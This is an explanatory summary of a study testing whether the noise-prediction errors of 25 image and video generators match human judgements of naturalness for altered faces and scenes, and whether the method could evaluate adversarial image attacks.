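Image generators learn from huge numbers of photographs, so they might make larger prediction errors on unnatural pictures. In October 2026, Fukiage tested this with 25 image and video generators in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* For a diffusion model, the test adds random noise to a picture and measures the model's error in predicting that noise, averaged over many noise levels and random draws.

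Fukiage made pairs of pictures that differed in a controlled way. For 140 photographs of faces, Fukiage turned the eyes and mouth upside down and showed people each face both upright and inverted. The altered face looks grotesque when upright but almost normal when inverted, which is a well-known illusion. Another 288 pairs showed computer-made scenes with wrong shadows, reflections or light directions. The 248 participants rated the naturalness of single pictures from 1 to 5, and each picture received about 26 to 36 ratings.

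The more a model's error rose from the original to the altered picture, the more human ratings tended to fall. Across the 25 models, the median correlation was 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for scenes, and the best models reached 0.84 and 0.64. Part of the correlation for faces reflects the difference between upright and inverted ones, and within those groups the median fell to 0.41. Standard quality scores correlated less strongly with the ratings. The median for five measures that compare a picture with its original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, was 0.10 for faces and 0.25 for scenes.

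The error on a single picture was almost useless, with median correlations between −0.20 and 0.24. It depended mostly on the picture's content and complexity, a problem that also affects likelihood tests. Removing a shadow could even lower the error, although it made the scene less natural. The method therefore needs the original picture for comparison, which a researcher testing an attack usually has but a viewer or a filter doesn't.

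It is also unclear whether the method would work on adversarial images, because Fukiage didn't test any. The alterations rearranged existing parts of each picture and left its fine texture and colours largely unchanged, whereas pixel attacks mainly change fine texture. On a standard collection of distorted photographs, the models' errors did not correspond to human judgements across different types of distortion. The models also responded only weakly to reflections of the wrong colour, which people disliked strongly, so they might fail to detect the faults of recolouring attacks such as NCF. Attacks built on diffusion models are a further problem, because the same kind of model would both generate and judge their images. Fazlija and colleagues have published their adversarial images and more than 34,000 human ratings, so other researchers could test the method on all six attacks without recruiting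 new raters.
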